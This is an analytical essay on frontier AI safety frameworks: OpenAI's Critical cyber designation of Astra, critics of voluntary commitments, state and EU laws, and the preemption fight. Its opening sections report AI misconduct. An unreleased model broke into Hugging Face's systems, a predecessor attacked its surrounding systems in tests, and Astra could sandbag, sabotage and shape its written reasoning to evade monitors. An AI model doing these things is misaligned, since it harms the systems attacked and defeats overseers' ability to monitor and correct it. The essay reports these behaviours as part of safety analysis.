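In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether its new model, Astra, was too capable at hacking to develop as usual. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release.

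On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the designation, the company's first at this level. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a well-protected operating system.

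OpenAI stopped several kinds of work at different times and for different reasons:

| Work affected | What OpenAI did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Some frontier training, including some of Astra's | Paused it for two weeks | To secure its training systems after the Hugging Face incident, in which another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into that company's systems |
| Internal work with Astra | Paused whatever did not meet the new security requirements | Astra might be Critical |
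| Its largest training run, for future versions of Astra | Held it back until 28 August | To set higher standards for safety and security during training |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Was still holding them back on 1 September | The same |

The restrictions on Astra from 7 August are better evidence that the threshold worked than the two-week pause, which attracted the most attention. OpenAI tied the restrictions directly to the Critical threshold, but it might have paused after the incident even without a framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

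OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Before release, OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems look for requests that the model fails to refuse, and OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off.

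OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Some of the monitoring relies on reading a model's written reasoning, and Astra is better at controlling what it writes there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found this trend worrying but thought the model's better behaviour and other safeguards were enough for release.

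The developer accepted an inconvenient result and followed the procedure it had promised, but no outside body had to agree, so the case does not show that the safeguards were adequate. The threshold probably helped, because a working attack on a browser is much harder to explain away than a faster rate of progress, which could have many causes.

### The promised rewrite and the preparedness team

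On 18 August, while much of this work was still paused, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, security and alignment together across training and deployment, and to reflect future models' capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already under way. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company thought the document, mostly from 2023, no longer suited its newest systems.

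The rewrite had not appeared when OpenAI released Astra. *Path to Astra* applies the existing thresholds and does not mention the rewrite, and the latest version in Zhu's September 2026 collection is from April 2025. OpenAI therefore judged Astra by rules it had written well before it knew the result, which makes the designation more credible.

The new version could still change what the Critical designation means for later models. OpenAI may add requirements for training, where its recent problems occurred. It may also raise the Critical threshold now that one of its products exceeds it. Readers could tell these changes apart by checking whether Astra would still count as Critical and whether such a model would still need safeguards during development.

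In August, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and argued that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. A day later, OpenAI replied: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

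The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, but neither side disputes that OpenAI has assigned biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. They disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a preparedness team. OpenAI reached its conclusion on Astra about a week after the reported closure, so it could evidently still assess a model and act on the result. It is less clear whether a dispersed group could resist pressure to release a model as effectively as a single team could.

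### When does a dispute become permanent?

To identify a permanent dispute, it is more useful to ask whether settling one case makes the next one easier. Counting disputes would not identify one, because developers release new models every few months and will have to interpret the same thresholds repeatedly even if the norm is healthy.

In the Astra case, OpenAI described the kind of attack that makes a model Critical, so it would probably have trouble arguing that a later model with the same ability is below the threshold, unless it first changed the definition. The case does not bind other companies, but their critics can now compare their models with Astra.

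The dispute over Anthropic's AI research threshold is closer to being permanent. The company changed the threshold's wording three times between February and July 2026, and it was less certain after each ruling than after the one before. This does not prove that Anthropic is avoiding the threshold. METR agreed with the conclusion about Opus 4.6, and one would expect a series of negative rulings if the models really are below the threshold. The wording has also become more precise since 2024, while DeepMind's has become vaguer.

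The evidence has become weaker as the wording has become more exact. Anthropic has moved from tests to a small survey and judgements about what is causing progress. Under the coding rule, a dispute over application becomes one over validity if no test could show that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic has not reached that point, because people could observe a model replacing the company's research staff or a clear doubling of progress, though only after the acceleration had begun.

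As one remedy, Anthropic itself suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. METR recommends tracking how quickly algorithms become more efficient and how much the company spends on research, and letting employees give probabilities as low as 1% in surveys.

Outside review would help too, particularly because Anthropic has more to lose than OpenAI did from a finding that a model has crossed the threshold. Astra's designation delayed OpenAI by a few weeks, whereas a highly capable model could oblige Anthropic to delay for as long as it had a clear lead. Yet Anthropic's policy requires outside review only after the company concedes that a model has crossed the threshold, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review.

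## Arguments that the commitments should not exist

People who argue about whether a model has crossed a threshold agree that crossing it should matter, but other critics do not. Some of these critics think developers should not slow down for safety at all, while others think private companies have no right to decide which dangers the public must accept.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the best-known early attack, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in October 2023, a month after Anthropic's first RSP took effect. According to 404 Media, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The manifesto belongs to a broader movement that, according to Gizmodo, aims to take the guardrails off technology. The movement's followers call themselves effective accelerationists, a play on effective altruism, a philanthropic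 movement with close ties to AI safety research.

Vice President JD Vance brought a milder version of this argument into government at the Paris summit in February 2025. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by then. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*), and he refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025). That October, the White House "AI czar", David Sacks, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. In September 2026, two days after the heads of four leading developers endorsed a slower pace, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

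These critics mostly addressed regulation or public warnings and said little about the companies' own frameworks, so the reader has to infer how much of the norm each argument would overturn if it were sound.

| Argument | Premise | Conclusion | Seoul prescriptions it would defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay is deadly | AI will save lives and create wealth, so every delay has victims | Nobody should slow AI down | Holding models back |
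| The risk is unproven | Nobody has shown that AI could cause a catastrophe | Developers should not give up real benefits to prevent one | Holding models back, and thresholds for dangers nobody has observed |
| Rules protect incumbents | Safety rules burden small companies most, and large ones lobby for them | Governments should reject such rules | None, while the commitments stay voluntary |
| China will win | Chinese developers will not slow down, and the leader will gain great power | American developers must not slow down either | Holding models back |

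### Delay costs lives and wealth

Andreessen believes AI can save lives "if we let it" and that today's medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, as quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). He also credits free markets with lifting people out of poverty and expects markets and innovation to keep raising living standards indefinitely, according to Fortune (2023).

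If AI would prevent a million deaths a year, a six-month delay would result in 500,000 deaths it could have prevented, and nobody could ever identify the victims.

A Fortune commentary (2023) replied with two questions: who is calling for slower AI in medicine, and what about the lives AI could end? The same general-purpose model may help both a cancer researcher and a hacker, and a developer that holds it back delays both, so the first question is a weak rebuttal. The second is stronger, because a delay is justified if it prevents more deaths, on average, than it causes. If a six-month delay causes 500,000 deaths, it must make a disaster that would kill 10 million people 5 percentage points less likely to be justified. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion of us, a reduction of one chance in 16,000 is enough.

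So Andreessen's argument cannot stand alone. It also needs catastrophe to be extremely unlikely, or delay to be useless in preventing it.

Even if Andreessen's argument succeeded, it would count only against holding models back and perhaps against very slow tests, since publishing a framework delays nothing. A pause can also be short, as with Astra, which was released within four weeks of the first warning. The years-long pause that Karnofsky worries about would be a much better example for Andreessen. But Andreessen objects to "any" deceleration, which implies that developers should never hold back a model, however dangerous, so under the coding rule he is contesting the pause commitment's validity.

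### Catastrophic risk is unproven

Trump compared fears of an AI takeover with "the Global Warming Scam" and the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). His comparison is closer to abuse than to argument, and Vance was more careful. According to Nover's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025), Vance complained that people at AI summits are often "too risk-averse" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

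R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation" against the precautionary principle. Under permissionless innovation, people may build something until somebody shows that it does harm, whereas the precautionary principle requires the builder to show first that it is reasonably safe.

Some evidence supports the sceptics, such as Anthropic's long and inconclusive search for proof of a high biological risk. Forecasts of human extinction also depend on reasoning about systems that nobody has built yet.

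But sceptics can accept an if-then commitment too, and an unproven risk is a reason to test more. Some of the dangers have also become easier to demonstrate since Vance spoke. The Hugging Face incident and Astra's attack on a browser show that models can carry out serious cyberattacks, one of the dangers the frameworks were written for, although they do not show that AI could wipe out humanity. A developer can take the threat of cyberattacks seriously without expecting robots to march into our cities, the scenario Trump ridiculed.

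The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out to remove "red tape" but kept the testing of frontier AI systems. It told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, to evaluate these systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). The administration would have no reason to order such tests if it thought the risks were wholly imaginary.

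The argument is strongest against pausing for dangers that tests have not yet revealed, such as a model that sabotages important work or suddenly accelerates AI research. Sceptics and developers disagree about how much evidence of these dangers should come before a pause, and neither side can cite a past case.

### Safety rules protect incumbents

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

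A safety law could plausibly help large companies by burdening their smaller competitors more. Suppose that complying with the law costs any company $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a startup with $20 million in revenue would spend 25%. The large company could sincerely support the law and still gain an advantage over the startup.

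The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted the accusation, called it "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also rebutted the charge and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic. But who would bear the cost of the rules matters more than whether Anthropic means well. California's duty to publish a framework falls on large developers. Only a company that can build a dangerous model has to hold one back, so nearly every startup is exempt.

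Developers who publish their models' weights have more reason to object. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot monitor users or restrict what they do, so requiring those safeguards could prevent developers from publishing the weights of dangerous models at all. That may be justified, but it would also remove a source of competition for companies that sell access to closed models.

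Trump's attack is hard to reconcile with Sacks's, because rules that bankrupt the leading companies cannot also protect them. In *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, Stan (2026) quotes him asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The two charges are consistent only if the companies expect the rules to be weak in practice, which Trump's words "if strongly implemented" allow for.

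Sacks's charge of regulatory capture does not apply directly to the voluntary commitments, because a company's promise binds only that company. Someone worried about capture still has a reason to resist them early, because they could become a template for law, as they did in California. Sacks, however, has come close to endorsing voluntary restraint. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He presumably did not expect them to accept, but he made voluntary restraint the test of a company's good faith.

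### Restraint hands the lead to China

On the same day, Sacks also promoted the view that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. If he believes it, he was daring American companies to do something he considers harmful to the country. Trump has made the same argument about China. He wrote that President Xi had "just announced" that China would not stand in the way of AI, though Stan points out that Trump did not say where.

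The strongest form of the argument is that powerful AI could bring large military and economic advantages, no Chinese developer has published a safety framework of the kind agreed in Seoul, and an American company cannot make a Chinese developer slow down by setting an example. This form does not depend on anything Xi has promised.

Amodei accepts much of this argument. In his essay calling for a slower pace, he wrote that democracies can slow down only as far as American companies' lead over authoritarian countries allows. If they slow down more than that, he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead. Suppose the lead is six months of progress, and American companies slow to three quarters of their former speed while Chinese companies maintain theirs. The lead would shrink by three months a year and run out after two years, so the practical question is how to use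 that period of greater caution.

Altman replies that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). This is a statement of principle, and someone who fears Chinese dominance more than an accident can reject it. A stronger reply is that some safeguards protect the American lead. A Chinese group that stole an American model's weights would quickly catch up, so a company that waits until its security is adequate may lose less of its lead than one that hurries.

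China's government also sees dangers in AI. RTL Today reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September that AI threatened the country's security, and singled out American models' hacking abilities. But he was worried about what foreign powers might do with AI, and a government with that fear may well decide to speed up its own AI development.

The argument gives no reason to stop testing models, and it counts against pausing only when the race is close. Amodei disputes how far the duty to hold back applies, because he thinks companies can exercise some restraint now and more if China joins. *"I am the Hoax Buster"* (Basu, 2026) reports Trump's argument that any slowdown would squander the American lead. Taken literally, that rules out every pause, which makes it an attack on the commitment's validity.

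### The case for law instead of promises

Other critics want dangerous models held back but object to leaving that decision to the companies that develop them. In May 2026, Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, responded to reports that the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests before release. According to *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), he argued that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" and called for a mandatory review "with real teeth", like those for aviation, medicines and nuclear power.

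He argued that self-regulation does not work because companies will give way under commercial pressure. The weakened frameworks support this. He also argued that no single company should have the discretion to release a system that could wreak havoc, a claim that holds even if companies behave well. The institute's example was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which it thought could have done enormous damage online. Anthropic chose not to release the model broadly, as the pause commitment calls for, but the institute objected that the company could have chosen differently.

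The argument is that a public authority should make the decision because the people who would suffer from a mistake have had no say. Wiener's view that the people a norm affects need regular access to arguments about it gives this argument some support.

This is validity contestation, because Aguirre denies that a company's own promise is a proper basis for deciding what is safe enough, and no better wording of the promise would satisfy him. He shares the promise's aim, though, and under the law he wants, developers would still test their models and withhold the dangerous ones, but they would no longer make the final decisions about the thresholds or the results.

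Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect attacks on a norm's validity to weaken it because people stop condemning violations. But Aguirre's institute condemns violations more loudly than almost anyone, and its safety index is one of the main reasons the public heard about the weakened pledges. A count that included both his statements and Andreessen's as attacks on the norm would therefore be badly misleading.

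Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that law is slow and that promises such as the White House commitments of 2023 fill the gap until it arrives. They rarely claim that promises are better than law. OpenAI says it is pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, and Amodei has also called for government regulation. The objection that is harder for defenders to answer is that promises may delay legislation, if politicians can cite them as proof that companies are already dealing with the problem.

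A different complaint from the left is about which risks the commitments cover. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of an apocalypse distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. This is a reason to widen the frameworks beyond severe future risks, or to distrust the people who wrote them, but a weak reason to stop testing for those risks.

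### How much power the challengers hold

In the historical cases that Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues studied, what happened to a norm depended on the relative power of its challengers. The accelerationists are powerful by that measure. Their best-known text in 2023 was an investor's essay, but by September 2026 the president was making some of the same arguments, with support from Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson.

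They also have support from business. The US Chamber of Commerce's Richards (2025) welcomed Vance's turn away from treating AI as "inherently a safety issue". In *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies the chips that most developers depend on, has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can". In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting much of the online hostility to people who warn about AI, though he acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote the warnings.

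Some of this power goes into making safety advocates unpopular. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration has run a pro-AI meme campaign that casts effective altruists as the enemy. In *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, Curi and Caputo (2026) describe a memo they obtained, which was written by an outside Trump adviser and was circulating in the White House. The adviser blames effective altruists for an "AI-doom pipeline" and names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. Amodei says he is not a member. Curi and Caputo add that such attacks worry investors as Anthropic prepares to go public.

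Norms usually last because someone pressures violators to comply. Here, the most powerful government involved is pressuring a company that argues for restraint, which could discourage others from arguing for it.

The challengers' power is limited. The president can oppose laws, and his administration has campaigned against state laws, but he cannot remove a clause from a company's framework. His own side is also divided. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) relays a report that officials were quietly split over whether to rein in AI. Members of Congress who want to act have been pressing Johnson to keep the House in session, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

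### What the developers themselves say

No leading developer appears to have rejected the commitments outright. In September 2026, Amodei published a call to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all backed it within nine hours. Musk's support was the most surprising because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came closest to dissenting. He opposed a coordinated slowdown and argued that market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him as saying, "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them." This is a fair point about products that ignore their users' instructions, but it does not help with a user who wants a model to follow instructions to attack a hospital's computers. Liability might help in that case if the company survives the lawsuit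 and the victims can show what its model did.

Zuckerberg rejects collective restraint but accepts, at least in words, individual restraint. He said it is up to each company to ensure that its technology is safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), and that companies could pause development over safety concerns, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Meta had published a new version of its framework five months earlier. Anthropic has held almost the reverse position since February. Trump's allies treat it as the face of "doomerism", yet it has argued more openly than any other company against a duty to pause alone.

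Nvidia has a similar gap between its chief executive's slogans and its documents. It is one of the twelve developers with a published framework. At the end of September, Huang sat beside Trump at the White House and said "Safety is how trust is earned" (quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Seoul signatories that had not published a framework by December 2025 are harder to interpret, because their silence does not show that they reject the promise.

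Developers risked little by speaking in favor of safety in 2023, when the White House was asking them to. They risked more once the president was calling such warnings a "SICK conspiracy", so most developers' continued support for safety in public is better, though not conclusive, evidence that they accept the norm. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it does not choose. A company with that motive would talk the same way whether or not it intended to hold anything back.

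## Federal preemption of state AI safety laws

Since 2025, the European Union and three American states have written parts of the Seoul commitments into law. Developers cannot repeal these laws, although they can rewrite their voluntary frameworks whenever they like. Much of the argument over safety has moved to Congress, where the main issue is preemption, the use of federal law to override state law on the same subject.

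### How the promises became law

California acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. In the bill's findings, the Legislature noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them were reporting enough to protect the public. The law made the leading companies' voluntary practice compulsory for every company of similar size.

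SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds and reviews safeguards before releasing a model. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

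Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois largely followed it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed final version | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
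| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The state's law also creates an office that can add reporting requirements without new legislation, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The other two states have no equivalent to the Illinois audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

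The penalties are small. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. But if a state attorney general sued a company for breaking its own framework, the case would be public and a court would decide whether the company had followed the framework. Nobody could force such a ruling while the commitments were voluntary.

California law does not require developers to withhold a dangerous model. A pause commitment becomes enforceable only if a company writes it into its framework, and the company can later remove it if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Because a company now risks a penalty for breaking its commitments, its lawyers have a reason to recommend making fewer.

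New York came closer to legally requiring developers to withhold dangerous models. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Wiley's summary of the final law lists no such ban. The governor also negotiated penalties far below the bill's $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

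Amendments also weakened SB 53 before it passed. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and made some types of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. An earlier version would also have required audits starting in 2030. California legislators dropped that requirement, but Illinois legislators have revived it with an earlier start date.

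### The European code and Meta's refusal

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine companies that don't comply with the Act up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

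The code is also closer to the pause commitment than any of the state laws are. Its signatories agree to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as it does under a voluntary framework, but it has to explain them to a regulator.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

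Meta's refusal looks more like applicatory contestation than a rejection of the norm. Kaplan's specific complaints were about how the code interprets the Act, and Meta had its own safety framework. Meta must still obey the Act, so it has to show in some other way that it has dealt with the risks. Kaplan's remark about Europe's path was broader, but it did not deny that a developer should test a dangerous model.

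### The case for and against one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that a model released in one state is available in all of them, so it makes little sense for each state to write its own rules. Companies already face two deadlines for reporting the same incident, and from 2028 only one of the three states will require an audit. In an announcement on Capitol Releases by the sponsors of a federal bill, Congressman Peters welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". The federal government also has a better claim to expertise on some dangers, since it holds the classified information needed to judge whether a model could help with a nuclear or biological weapon.

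The patchwork of state laws is less of a problem for frontier developers than the term suggests. New York deliberately adopted California's definitions and thresholds, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours can meet both states' deadlines. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have created what is essentially a national framework without Congress. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market. Compliance could become harder if more states pass laws that conflict with these. People in the other 47 states also had no vote on the current rules.

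The case against preemption depends on what would replace the state laws. If Congress blocked them and put nothing in their place, it would remove the only American laws written to enforce developers' published safety frameworks. Developers would still have the frameworks, but no American official would have a specific power to penalise a company for breaking one. Some enforcement would remain, because European law would still apply to models sold in Europe, and general laws against deceiving customers might cover a false safety claim.

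Those laws have not clearly stopped developers from weakening their frameworks, and Zhu found no sign so far that California's law has reduced unannounced changes. They still give the norm some support, because they make an attorney general responsible for responding to violations.

SB 53 allows California to let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. The same standard can help distinguish proposals to replace state duties from proposals to repeal them. Someone who proposes to replace all the state duties on those terms accepts the norm and disputes only who should apply it, while someone who wants to override them without a replacement is contesting the validity of a binding duty, though possibly not of a voluntary one.

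### From the moratorium to the executive order

The first serious attempt at preemption came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The bill included no federal safety duty for frontier developers in place of state rules. None of the three state laws existed yet, so the moratorium would have blocked the norm before it began to enter American law.

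In the Senate, supporters tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband, then tried to save it by shortening it. On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin shows how little support there was for overriding states with nothing in return, but it is weaker evidence of support for frontier safety rules, because many opponents worried more about the moratorium's effect on laws protecting children and performers.

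Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill later that year, but dropped the idea. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose access to some broadband funds. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preserve some state powers, including those over child safety.

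An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal rule. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws and has contested every federal attempt to do so since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also did not deter Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days later.

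Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats the court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case. The order had criticised by name that law, which concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. A ruling on it would do little to settle whether a state can make a developer publish a plan for catastrophic risks, unless the court decided that states may not regulate AI models at all.

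The order is hard to classify from its wording alone, because a national framework could be strong or weak. In practice, it sought to weaken the state laws immediately and left Congress to replace them. Until Congress passed a replacement, a successful lawsuit against SB 53 would have had the same effect in California as the moratorium.

### Campaign money

The industry also began spending on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding, some of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it raised $125 million that year. Meta separately set aside $65 million for state elections.

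On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes preemption without a strong federal standard. Public First hoped to raise at least $50 million in total, which would still have left it far behind its opponents.

Leading the Future says it wants one national framework, which could be either kind of contestation. Its choice of targets is more informative. The first was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Spending against Bores did not change the law, but it showed other legislators that they might be targeted for sponsoring a similar bill. The spending therefore works against the norm even if the donors would accept a federal rule, because few norms spread when the people promoting them expect punishment.

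### The federal bills of 2026

Proposals in Congress became more substantial in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's criticism that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

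After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors turned the relevant parts into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits, and report critical incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The sponsors also narrowed the preemption. According to their announcement on Capitol Releases, the advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill.

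Federal audits would be stricter than anything in California or New York law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill would still override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a reporting channel matters because an employee may be the only person who knows that a company skipped a test. But most of the dispute was about how strong the federal duties should be and how much room to leave the states, so both sides assumed that developers should have duties.

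### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it was a legislative version of proposals the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, independent evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, but leave laws on child safety and civil rights in place. The laws overridden would include SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In exchange, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers' models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long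 as the fee did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

The more disputed part was about stopping a dangerous model. The government could block one only through these steps:

1. The model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
2. The risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.
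3. The Commerce Department asks a federal court for an order and makes its own case, whatever the evaluator has found.
4. The court decides without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and considers the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Under the draft bill, no other agency or official could suspend a model. The bill was also meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

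The figures in the first step come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks a company must assess and disclose. SB 53 requires those risks to be "material", whereas Anthropic's draft allows intervention only when the risk is imminent. If an evaluator found that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but nobody knew of anyone planning to try, a judge might well call the risk foreseeable but not imminent. An if-then commitment, however, would have the developer hold the model back in that situation.

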